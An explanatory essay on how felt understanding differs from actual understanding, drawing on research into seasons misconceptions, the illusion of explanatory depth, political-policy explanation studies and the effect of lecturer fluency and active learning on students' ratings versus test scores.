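# Felt understanding and actual understanding as standards for a good explanation

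## What is the difference between feeling that you understand and understanding?

An explanation answers a question about why or how something is so. People who receive one usually come away with a sense of whether it worked. That sense is different from what they can do with the explanation afterwards, and psychologists, teachers and philosophers have asked how closely the two are related. This matters in practice because people often judge explanations by rating them. A *rating* is any score or choice by which people say which explanation is better, clearer or more helpful. For example, students score their lecturers, and AI developers train models on people's choices between two answers.

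### The seasons

Suppose a teacher in Chicago tells a pupil that summer comes because the Earth is closer to the Sun. The pupil knows that a fire feels hotter from close by, finds the answer satisfying and asks nothing more. In December, a cousin in Sydney mentions the summer heat there, and the pupil cannot explain why it is summer in Australia.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and adds that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that the person asking wants to know why one thing happened rather than another. The idea that seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun seems to explain why Chicago is hotter in July than in January. It can't explain why July is hot in Chicago and cold in Sydney, since both cities are practically the same distance from the Sun. It is also wrong about Chicago, because the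 Earth is farther from the Sun in July than in January. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* grants that the idea makes sense, but gives the Earth's closest distance as 91.4 million miles, in January, and its farthest as 94.5 million, in July.

The correct explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis leans about 23.5 degrees from upright and points in the same direction all year. In June the northern end leans towards the Sun, so in the northern hemisphere the Sun climbs higher, its light strikes the ground more directly, and the days last longer. Six months later the Earth is on the other side of its orbit and the northern end leans away from the Sun, so the southern hemisphere gets the long days and direct light. According to National Geographic, the tilt changes the solar energy reaching the middle latitudes by roughly 50 percent, compared with about seven percent from the Earth's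 changing distance from the Sun.

A pupil who has grasped this can work out the Sydney case on her own. She can also answer questions the teacher never raised, such as why winter days are short or why temperatures near the equator hardly change over the year. Scientific American's *Earth's Aphelion Isn't the Reason for the Seasons* (2023) also traces the equator's steady temperatures to the axis. The distance story explains neither the short days nor the steady temperatures, because a nearer Sun would not lengthen the day and would warm the equator along with everywhere else.

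### Felt understanding, actual understanding and satisfaction

*Felt understanding* is the feeling of having grasped why or how something is so. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their own understanding. *Actual understanding* is the ability to use an explanation correctly to predict, answer "what if" questions, solve new cases and spot errors. *Explanatory satisfaction* is a person's sense that an explanation is good and leaves nothing important unanswered.

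Feeling that you understand something is closely related to being satisfied with the explanation, but a pupil may feel sure how the tilt of the Earth's axis produces summer and still be dissatisfied because she wants to know why the axis is tilted. Satisfaction also depends on general preferences. Lombrozo, in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, reports that children and adults systematically favour simple and broad explanations, especially when they lack direct evidence of what is probable. This preference for simplicity may add to the appeal of the mistaken explanation that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun.

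Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than a sensation or an experience. Someone who understands a thing knows what depends on what, and can therefore draw correct conclusions about it, including what would have happened if things had been different. Ylikoski treats the *sense* of understanding as a separate and fallible signal. It is useful because complete knowledge of anything would take forever, and people need some way to judge when they know enough to stop looking, but it can come too early, as it did for the pupil in Chicago.

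Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a special ability. Alison Hills describes it as "cognitive control" over the connections between ideas, while Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa think it takes no abilities beyond those that ordinary knowledge already requires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Understanding*, 2021). The dispute makes little difference to how understanding is measured. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody observes knowledge directly either, so examiners find out what people know from the answers they can give.

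Whether an explanation is correct is a separate matter, because it doesn't depend on the listener. The tilt of Earth's axis is the correct explanation for the seasons, rather than Earth's distance from the sun, regardless of who is listening or how closely.

### Four combinations

Felt and actual understanding can each be present or absent.

| | Actual understanding present | Actual understanding absent |
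|---|---|---|
| **Felt understanding present** | A pupil finds the axis explanation clear and can say why December is summer in Sydney. | A pupil finds the distance story clear and cannot say why December is summer in Sydney. |
| **Felt understanding absent** | A pupil believes the axis explanation went over her head, yet answers correctly about Sydney, the equator and the length of the day. | A pupil sits through a lecture on "obliquity" and "insolation", follows none of it and knows as much. |

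The pupil who is lost in the lecture is in some ways better off than the one who believes the distance story, because she has a reason to ask again. The philosopher Carl Hempel had cases like the distance story in mind when he warned, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an answer can resolve a questioner's puzzlement and still be inadequate for science. People can also underestimate their understanding. Ylikoski allows that they sometimes understand without feeling that they do, and thinks it would be surprising if the feeling tracked the ability exactly.

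A correct starting point does not guarantee actual understanding. In *Preservice Elementary Teachers' Conceptions of the Causes of Seasons*, Atwood and Atwood (1996) asked 49 trainee teachers at an American university to write down what causes the seasons. Eighteen named the Earth's distance from the Sun. Another six correctly mentioned the Earth's tilt but made the same mistake, reasoning that the tilt makes one part of the Earth hotter by bringing it closer to the Sun. Atwood and Atwood did not record how sure the trainees felt.

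### Tests of actual understanding

The simplest test is to ask people to repeat an explanation, but they can pass it by rote memory. After the written question, Atwood and Atwood gave each trainee a model Sun and a choice of two model Earths, one upright and one leaning, and asked for a demonstration of the seasons. Of the 49 trainees, 38 picked the leaning Earth, so most probably remembered that the axis leans, but only one could use the lean to explain the seasons.

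Asking people to make predictions is a more demanding test, but they can often predict correctly from a calendar without an explanation, and a false explanation sometimes gives the right forecast. Somebody in Sydney who believes that the seasons depend on Earth's distance from the Sun, and who has looked up when Earth is closest, will correctly expect a hot January. A test that requires a spoken explanation, on the other hand, will underrate some people's understanding. As Ylikoski points out, people may predict how a thing will behave, or handle it skilfully, without being able to put what they know into words.

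"What if" questions change a condition and ask what follows. For example, if the Earth's axis stood upright, the seasons would nearly vanish, leaving only a slight warming of the whole planet around January. Barman and colleagues put such questions at the top of a three-level scale. "What" questions test whether a person can retrieve the facts, "why" questions whether she can assemble them into an explanation, and "what if" questions whether she can use that explanation. The researchers argue that anyone who can answer a "what if" question should be able to answer a "why" question too, but not the reverse, because a pupil can memorise the answer to a familiar "why" question. They suggest varying the contrast ("why this and not that?") to make memorising harder. Miller instead counts "what if" as a kind of "how" question and ranks "why" as the hardest, because answering it means mentally undoing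 events that did happen.

A right answer to a "what if" question may rest on bad reasoning or a guess, so *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which presents 220 such questions for testing AI models, scores the causal reasoning as well as the answer. The result also depends on how far the tester pursues the question. When Atwood and Atwood asked their trainees to arrange the models for summer in one hemisphere, 24 of the 49 did so correctly, but only one succeeded when they had to continue from summer to winter.

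A *transfer test* uses cases that were in neither the explanation nor the practice material. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine she has never seen. Similarly, a question about Mars can test whether a pupil understands the seasons. According to The Old Farmer's Almanac's *What Are Perihelion and Aphelion?*, spring and summer on Mars are warmer and shorter in the southern hemisphere than in the northern, because Mars comes closest to the Sun towards the end of the southern spring. A pupil who understands how tilt and distance each affect sunlight can work out that they reinforce each other in the south of Mars. But she may fail only because she doesn't know that Mars's orbit is much less circular than the Earth's, or succeed because she already knew about Mars. Barman and colleagues suggest testing students before and after teaching, with different questions on the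 same material. If the questions stayed the same, a higher score might show only that the student remembered them.

Finally, in an error-detection test, people read a flawed explanation and try to say what is wrong with it. The trainees' idea that the Earth's tilt causes summer by moving part of the Earth closer to the Sun would make a good test item. People who habitually doubt explanations will do well unless the tester includes some sound ones. It is also easier to sense that an explanation is wrong than to correct it.

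### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can compare measures of felt and actual understanding in different ways. *Calibration* is how closely the average level of felt understanding matches the level of actual understanding. *Discrimination* is how well ratings of felt understanding rank better explanations above worse ones, and it can be good even if all the ratings are too high.

In a hypothetical test of five explanations, A to E, readers of each one rate their understanding by estimating how many of ten new questions they could answer, and then answer the questions. The table gives the average test score for each explanation and two invented sets of ratings.

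| Explanation | Test score | Ratings two points too high | Ratings in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

The readers whose ratings are all two points too high have poor calibration but perfect discrimination, because in all ten possible pairs they gave the higher rating to the explanation that taught more. The reversed ratings have exactly the right average, but in every pair the higher rating goes to the explanation that taught less.

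Discrimination matters most when people use ratings to choose between explanations. If every rating is too high by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, since 10 minus 8 equals 8 minus 6. But if an attractive picture added three more points to B's rating alone, B would rise from 5 to 8, overtake C and draw level with D, and people choosing by ratings would make worse choices. Calibration matters more to a student deciding whether she can stop revising.

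*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination in people who read AI explanations. Participants saw a question with a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct, so they were judging the answer and not their own understanding of the subject. For calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, which is stricter than comparing two overall averages. For discrimination, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78, while participants' estimates scored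 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the two measures apply to any explainer.

### Effect sizes and study designs

Studies of explanation use different scales, from seven-point ratings to exam marks. To compare results, researchers often express a difference in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. If readers of one explanation average 65 on a test, readers of another average 60, and the SD of the scores is 10, the effect size is 0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the first explanation would score higher than about 69 percent of the readers of the second. With an effect of 0.2 SD, that figure would be about 58 percent. Half an SD on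 a rating and half an SD on a test are still different quantities, because each is relative to the spread of scores on its own scale.

In a *between-subject* design, different people receive different explanations, while in a *within-subject* design, the same people receive all of them. Steyvers and colleagues combined the two: separate groups read explanations from different models, and each participant in the second experiment read explanations in several styles that varied in length and expressions of doubt. Within-subject comparisons are more sensitive because a generous rater scores every explanation higher, which doesn't affect the differences between them.

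The drawback is that an earlier task can affect a later one. Atwood and Atwood gave their two tasks to the same 49 people, and the one trainee who succeeded with the models had begun with the distance story, stopped, stared at the models for a few seconds and corrected herself. The researchers inferred that handling the models had probably taught her something. It is also hard to test two explanations of the seasons on one pupil, who cannot unlearn the first before reading the second. Within-subject studies are therefore better suited to ratings than to learning, which is easier to test between subjects. Comparing effect sizes from the two kinds of study requires knowing which SD the researchers used. Some divide a within-subject difference by the SD of people's *changes* in score, which is often smaller. In the example above, if the same people had taken both tests and their two scores correlated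 at 0.8, that SD would be about 6.3, and the same five-point difference would be 0.8 SD.

### Two views of satisfaction

On the *evidential view*, the goal of an explanation is understanding, and finding the explanation satisfying is at most a sign of having understood. Trout (2002) takes this view in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, holding that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

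On the *constitutive view*, satisfying the listener is part of what makes an explanation good. An explanation that is correct and usable but leaves its listener dissatisfied falls short in that respect.

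## Do people overestimate how well they know how things work?

People tend to think they could explain how something works in more detail than they really can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this tendency, the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in 2002 after a series of studies, mostly of everyday devices. Their work is the best-known evidence that people's felt understanding of mechanisms exceeds their actual understanding.

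A zipper is a typical example. Nearly everyone can use one and knows that the slider joins two rows of teeth, but fewer can explain how. Inside the slider, a small wedge separates two channels that merge into one. When the slider moves up, the channels bring the rows together at an angle, so that a bump on each tooth drops into a hollow in the tooth opposite. When it moves down, the wedge forces the rows apart. Someone who knows this can work out that a worn slider leaves the teeth open behind it because it no longer presses them together firmly enough.

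### The procedure

Rozenblit and Keil first taught their participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper, and explained four of them. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the later steps in more detail, because they repeated the procedure with some changes. It runs as follows:

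1. Participants rate how well they understand each item on the list.
2. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of a few of the items.
3. They rate their understanding of those items again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question about a critical part of the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump causes air to enter the chamber, and give a third rating.
5. They read a short explanation by an expert and, in the light of it, rate once more how much they knew beforehand.
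6. They rate how well they understand the item now that they have read the expert's explanation.

The illusion shows up as a drop from participants' first rating to their next three. Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly at each of these steps in several of the studies, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. The blog Skeptophilia quotes Rozenblit and Keil as saying that the drop was smaller but still statistically significant when they warned participants about the test in advance. This was their answer to the objection that participants may have rated themselves generously at first because they did not expect a test.

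In a more recent experiment, reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people in the United States and Canada to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and rate all six again. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, or about 0.2 SD. Their version omitted the diagnostic question and the expert's explanation, each of which gives people a further reason to lower their ratings.

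The drop is a difference between two self-ratings, so it doesn't directly compare felt understanding with performance. Researchers infer that the second rating is more accurate because people give it just after trying to explain. The written explanations are more direct evidence. If a participant rates her understanding of zippers a 6 and then can't say what holds the teeth together, the 6 overstated her ability to explain zippers, whether or not she lowers it afterwards.

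### Facts, procedures and stories

To test whether people simply overrate everything they know, Rozenblit and Keil ran similar studies on other kinds of knowledge: facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as how to cook pasta, and narratives such as the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop in self-ratings was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives than for devices. Self-ratings also dropped for natural phenomena, such as how earthquakes occur.

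Ylikoski sets out several causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested. One is that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they have in their heads. A cyclist looking at her bicycle can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and may not notice that she is working out the mechanism by looking rather than from memory. For the same reason, people may judge a device by its visible parts and neglect the hidden ones.

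People may also overestimate their understanding because mechanisms can be explained at several levels. A driver who learns that the brakes slow the car may feel that she also understands the brake lines and pads, which she has never thought about. Explanations also have no obvious end point. People can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to name it, but they can't easily say in advance what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain, so they have trouble noticing when they lack one. Finally, people seldom explain how devices work, so they have few past failures to learn from. They cook pasta far more often, and can tell from the result whether they know how.

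*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that properties like these are peculiar to explanatory knowledge and cause the illusion. Keil also thinks people manage reasonably well despite it, because they have rough expectations about how things work and know how to rely on others who know more. Later researchers have added a social motive. Meyers and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, apparently because they think inflation is more respectable to know about.

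Both children and adults have this illusion. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) ran two studies with children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and asked adults to rate the children's explanations. The second- and fourth-graders overestimated their understanding of devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites studies that found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

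### Explaining a policy

If people overrate their knowledge of zippers, they may also overrate their knowledge of tax policy, with larger consequences. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether explaining a policy would lower people's ratings of how well they understood it and make their opinions more moderate. They recruited 198 Americans online, and each participant explained how two of six policies would work. The policies included a national flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and merit pay for teachers.

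Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured extremity as the distance between a participant's position and the neutral midpoint, which could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more modest after a poor explanation, so the researchers asked the other participants for their positions only after they had explained. Their average extremity was 1.19, also lower than the first group's initial 1.41.

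In a second experiment, some participants explained how a policy worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only those who explained became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues think this is because a reason can appeal to a value or a general principle, so people can give one without knowing much about the policy. Participants asked for reasons did rate their understanding slightly lower afterward, but the drop was mainly among those who couldn't think of any.

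In the third experiment, participants explained a policy or gave reasons, and could then donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned for or against it. Among people who began with the strongest views, those who gave reasons were more likely to donate than those who explained the policy.

Other researchers have been unable to reproduce the effect on attitudes. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three close, preregistered replications, all of which failed. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failure by Walker and colleagues in 2023 and no successes.

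One of the original researchers has since narrowed the claim. Sloman and Vives (2022), in *Is political extremism supported by an illusion of understanding?*, found that explaining an issue reduced both people's ratings of their own understanding and the extremity of their views when they judged the issue by its consequences, but not when it involved protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. Someone who opposes a practice as wrong in itself doesn't need a theory about its effects, so discovering that she lacks one gives her little reason to change her mind.

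This distinction is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain the failed replications. Crawford and Ruscio followed the original study closely, and most people would presumably judge a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system at least partly by its results. The original changes in attitude were also small, at 0.13 points out of three in the first experiment. The evidence that explaining a policy makes people more moderate is therefore weak. The drop in rated understanding has better support, because researchers have found it with devices and natural phenomena as well as policies.

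### What the first rating measures

Ratings may drop partly because participants misunderstand the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. She wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. If participants interpret the first rating question the same way, they are rating how well they know what a zipper does and how to use one. They then have to explain its mechanism, so their second rating is about how well they understand the mechanism.

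Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 students at Binghamton University. Half the conditions used Rozenblit and Keil's wording, which asks people how well they feel they understand each object. The other half asked specifically about each object's physical and mechanical workings. The students were later asked to explain two of the fifteen objects, a zipper and a manual air pump. The specific wording reduced the drop in ratings by about 0.6 SD. The researchers conclude that it eliminated the illusion for the air pump and reduced it for the zipper.

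Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also suspected that the students knew more than they wrote down. So before the explanation, they had some students name categories of object closely related to the one they had to explain, and describe the similarities and differences. They expected this to bring out deeper knowledge of the mechanism, but the explanations stayed shallow and the drop in ratings was larger. The students apparently had little more knowledge to bring out.

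In at least one later study, ratings still dropped under the specific wording. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues told participants to rate how well they could state precisely how each step causes the next, from start to finish. The initial ratings averaged about 3.5, compared with about 4 for the same six devices under the looser wording of the first experiment. The two experiments had different participants, but we would expect this difference if the looser wording had let people count other kinds of knowledge. The rating of the explained device still fell by 0.36 points, almost as much as before.

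People can also correct their overestimates without writing anything. The Psychologist describes experiments where participants only reflected on whether they could explain an object. The instruction worked less well when the researchers left out the phrase "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner". It seems people can sometimes tell that they don't know a mechanism, provided someone asks about it.

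For anyone who collects ratings of understanding, a misread question is as much of a problem as a false belief. Someone may say she understands zippers very well and mean that she has never had trouble with one. She isn't wrong about herself, but her rating is little evidence of whether she could repair one.

### Loss of confidence

The usual interpretation of the illusion is that trying to explain a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If so, explaining a zipper should barely change how well they think they understand speedometers. Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking participants to re-rate their understanding of every item on the list, including those they had not explained.

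In the first two experiments, all six items were devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (trade with China and legal immigration). In the second and third experiments, a separate group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how many points the average rating fell on the seven-point scale.

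| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell even among people who had only copied text. People often give a higher answer the first time they rate something about themselves, and some may reconsider just because the researcher asks again. These effects account for roughly half of the drop in the second experiment, so a study without a comparison group will overstate the effect of explaining.

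Explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the others, by at least as much as it lowered their rating for the thing they explained. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that the effect on unexplained items is larger, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the first experiment, the similarity of the two devices made no detectable difference. Similarly, in an earlier, unpublished study from 2015 by Roeder and Nelson, people who explained a flat tax then claimed to know less about merit pay for teachers.

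One weakness of the comparison with the copying group is that more people seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups, perhaps because explaining is harder than copying. Those who stayed may have been more willing to question themselves. Meyers and colleagues reply that if this accounted for the results, the effects should have been larger in the third experiment, where dropout was more uneven, but they were smaller.

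Failing to explain a zipper may lower people's confidence in general, so that they rate themselves lower on whatever comes next. In that case, the lower rating for speedometers would not be evidence of how much they know about speedometers. Or they may be drawing a sensible inference. Someone who has just found that she knew less about zippers than she felt she did has reason to distrust the same feeling about speedometers and snow.

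The experiments can't show whether explaining lowers people's confidence in general or only their confidence about mechanisms, because every item asked how something works or what effects it has. A better test would be to have people explain a zipper and then re-rate their knowledge of capital cities. That rating should drop only if the loss of confidence is general. Sloman and Vives's finding that explaining doesn't lower rated understanding of every political issue is some evidence against a general loss.

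How far people's ratings of their own understanding drop after they try to explain something is a poor measure of how wrong they were about that item. Part of the drop comes from being asked twice, part from the wording of the first question, and part from a reaction that spreads to other items. Many people do know less about mechanisms than they say, but their shallow written explanations are better evidence of this than the drop in their ratings.

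The drop in people's ratings of their understanding reflects how much they had overestimated it (calibration), not how well they can tell which devices they understand better (discrimination). But if people judge their understanding by a device's visible parts, discrimination would suffer too, because they would overestimate their understanding of a device with many visible and few hidden parts more than that of a sealed box.

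### One's own knowledge and other people's explanations

Nearly all of these ratings concern what people knew before the experiment began. Someone judging an explanation from a teacher, a book or a computer has the explanation in front of them, and may be rating its quality, what they have learned from it, or both. People who overrate their existing knowledge of zippers won't necessarily overrate a good explanation of zippers, and there is even less reason to think they will prefer a bad explanation to a good one.

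Some authors have nevertheless applied the illusion to people who are given explanations. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites Rozenblit and Keil for the claim that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. The proposed reason is that viewers who follow what they can observe in a video assume that they also understand the underlying mechanism. This fits Keil's point about levels. But participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something themselves, and that drop is not evidence that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone else does the explaining.

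In the original procedure, only the last rating concerns an explanation participants have received. They give it after reading the expert's account, and the procedure ends there, without testing whether the rating is justified. A transfer test would show this, for example by asking participants who had just read about the air pump what would happen if one of its valves stuck open.

Research on internet searching is closer to the situation of someone who is given an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, citing work by Fisher and colleagues, suggests that people feel they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Meyers and colleagues mention a similar proposal, that people with internet access on their phones mistake access to knowledge for knowledge itself. If this is right, readers may think they know an explanation they have only found, and overestimate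 what they could do without the page.

That is still an error people make about themselves, and it could inflate the ratings of good and bad explanations equally. Ease of reading is more likely to raise some ratings more than others.

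## Why does an explanation that is easy to follow seem to teach more?

*Fluency* is the ease with which people read, hear or follow something. A teacher who explains the seasons in good order and without hesitating gives a fluent explanation, and her pupils are likely to think they have learned a lot. Psychologists call this a *judgment of learning*, a learner's estimate of how much she has learned or how well she will do on a test. Learners act on these judgments, so a pupil who thinks she has mastered the seasons stops revising them.

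### Judging learning from cues

People can't inspect their own learning directly. On Monday, a pupil has no way to look into her memory and check whether she will still be able to explain the Sydney summer on Friday. She has to infer it from the evidence she has at the time, roughly as follows:

1. She follows the explanation, with more or less effort.
2. When she wonders how much she has learned, she looks for cues. Ease is one. Others are how hard the topic seems, how good she usually is at learning and how tired she feels.
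3. She takes the ease as a sign that she has learned, although it may come from the teacher's delivery or the size of the print.
4. She decides whether to go on studying.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, distinguish two ways in which ease could affect the judgment. The feeling of ease could raise it directly, without any reasoning, or ease could affect it through the learner's beliefs. For example, a learner who believes that people remember large print better might predict a higher score for that reason. A teacher could presumably correct the belief more easily than the feeling.

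Ease is a good cue to how much a reader will learn when whatever makes an explanation easy to follow also makes it easier to learn. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues cite research in which a less coherent version of a passage lowered both readers' confidence that they would remember it and how much they remembered. Prior knowledge can also make ease a good cue. A nurse finds an article about blood pressure easy partly because she already knows much of what it says, and she would probably do well on a test about it.

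An explanation can seem to teach more than it does when it is made easier to follow in ways that don't improve learning. Carpenter and colleagues review other research in which people expected to do better on material in a larger font, or on foreign words with pictures beside them, but didn't. Witherby and Carpenter (2022), in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*, describe a similar effect in an experiment by Sanchez and Khan. Students learned equally well from the same lecture whether the speaker was a native English speaker or had a foreign accent, but they rated the native speaker as the more effective teacher.

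Ease also misleads when an explanation spares learners work they needed to do. A student who repeats a definition five times in a row finds it easier each time, because it is still in her short-term memory. If she spread the repetitions over a week, each would be harder, but she would remember the definition longer.

Some psychologists doubt that the effects found in the laboratory matter much elsewhere. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that artificial differences in how easy material is to perceive are unlikely to harm how students actually study. It recommends research on more natural differences, such as how clearly a lecturer speaks.

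### A fluent and a halting lecturer

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues made two videos in which the same lecturer explained a scientific concept from the same script. In one, she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other, she hunched over a desk, read from her notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly. Each student watched one video, predicted how much they would remember and later took a memory test.

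Students rated the fluent lecturer 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting one 1.5, but the two groups' test scores did not differs significantly. Students who watched the halting version predicted their scores fairly accurately, while those who watched the fluent version predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did.

The videos lasted only about a minute, covered ten simple ideas and showed only the lecturer, so students had little else to base their predictions on. For the follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture with animated slides, written for a real class on signal detection theory, which deals with telling signals from noise. Students heard but did not see the lecturer, who spoke either smoothly or with hesitations and many "ums". Witherby and Carpenter later had students watch the same lecture online, wherever they liked. The table shows the average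 predicted and actual scores on the 20-question test, in percent.

| Experiment | Predicted, fluent | Predicted, halting | Actual, fluent | Actual, halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, immediate test | 62 | 62 | 66 | 65 |
| Laboratory, test after 10 minutes | 44 | 48 | 56 | 62 |
| Laboratory, test after a day | 63 | 57 | 60 | 52 |
| Online, first experiment | 53 | 48 | 61 | 54 |
| Online, second experiment (clear slides) | 52 | 54 | 56 | 57 |

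The two groups' predictions never differed significantly, and in most of the experiments students did better than they had predicted. With a longer lecture, most students seem to have used better cues. When Carpenter and colleagues asked what they had based their predictions on, more than half gave a lot of weight to the material and to their own ability. Only twelve of those who heard the fluent version (27 percent) gave as much weight to the lecturer. These twelve overestimated their scores, whereas the 21 who relied on the halting lecturer did not. Twelve students is a very small group, but among everyone who heard the fluent version, those who relied more on the lecturer also tended to be more overconfident.

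The effect of a lecturer's fluency on students' ratings depends on what the students are asked. In all three laboratory experiments, students rated the fluent lecturer as more effective, by between 0.5 and 1.3 SD. When Witherby and Carpenter asked online students how well they had learned the material, ratings were higher for the fluent version by about 0.5 SD in the first experiment and 0.4 SD in the second. When they asked the same students to predict their test scores, fluency made no reliable difference. Asking readers how good an explanation is is therefore likely to reflect its polish more than asking them what they can now do.

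Fluent delivery sometimes helps people learn. In the laboratory experiment with a test a day later, students who had heard the fluent version scored a statistically significant eight points higher. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, ran three experiments and found that a fluent lecturer generally raised both students' predictions and their recall. But Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found that fluency raised students' confidence without improving their learning. Together, these experiments suggest that a smooth delivery has little or no effect on learning, and that any effect is more likely to be good than bad. Someone who chose the fluent lecturer because of her ratings would usually learn no less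 as a result.

### Lectures and active classes

People who choose explanations by their ratings can lose more when an explanation is easy because it leaves them nothing to do. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this in two introductory physics courses at Harvard, one in the spring and one in the fall. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two 90-minute classes. For the first class, on static equilibrium, one group had a lecture and the other had an "active" class. The groups swapped for the second class, on fluids. Of the 157 students, 149 completed the study.

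Both groups received the same slides and problem handouts. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor asked questions and helped. The instructor then gave the same full solution as in the lecture. Each instructor taught one class of each kind, and neither had taught these students before.

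At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The test writer worked from a list of learning objectives without seeing the teaching materials, and the instructors did not see the tests. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their feeling of learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class did better than about 68 percent of those in the lecture.

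Students in both kinds of class felt that they had learned something, but they gave higher ratings to the kind that taught them less. A department that used these ratings to choose a teaching method would choose the worse one. The feeling-of-learning score also measured satisfaction, because it included questions about the quality of the teaching and whether students wanted all their physics classes taught that way. But the result was nearly the same when the researchers used only the statement about having learned a great deal.

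Deslauriers and colleagues conclude that students took the extra effort of the active class as a sign that they were learning less. Consistent with this, UC Merced reports that students afterwards described the lectures as smooth and easy to follow, and complained that the active sessions lacked structure. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, since the regular classes were mostly lectures with occasional quizzes and questions, and students had to get used to the active format in a single session.

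If unfamiliarity matters, students' opinions of active classes should improve with experience. Deslauriers and colleagues say that students can discover the value of these classes over a semester, but may learn less in the meantime. They advise teachers to correct the misperception early, and describe an intervention that worked. Without such help, the misperception may last. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5 percent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in courses with little. The students were not randomly assigned, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

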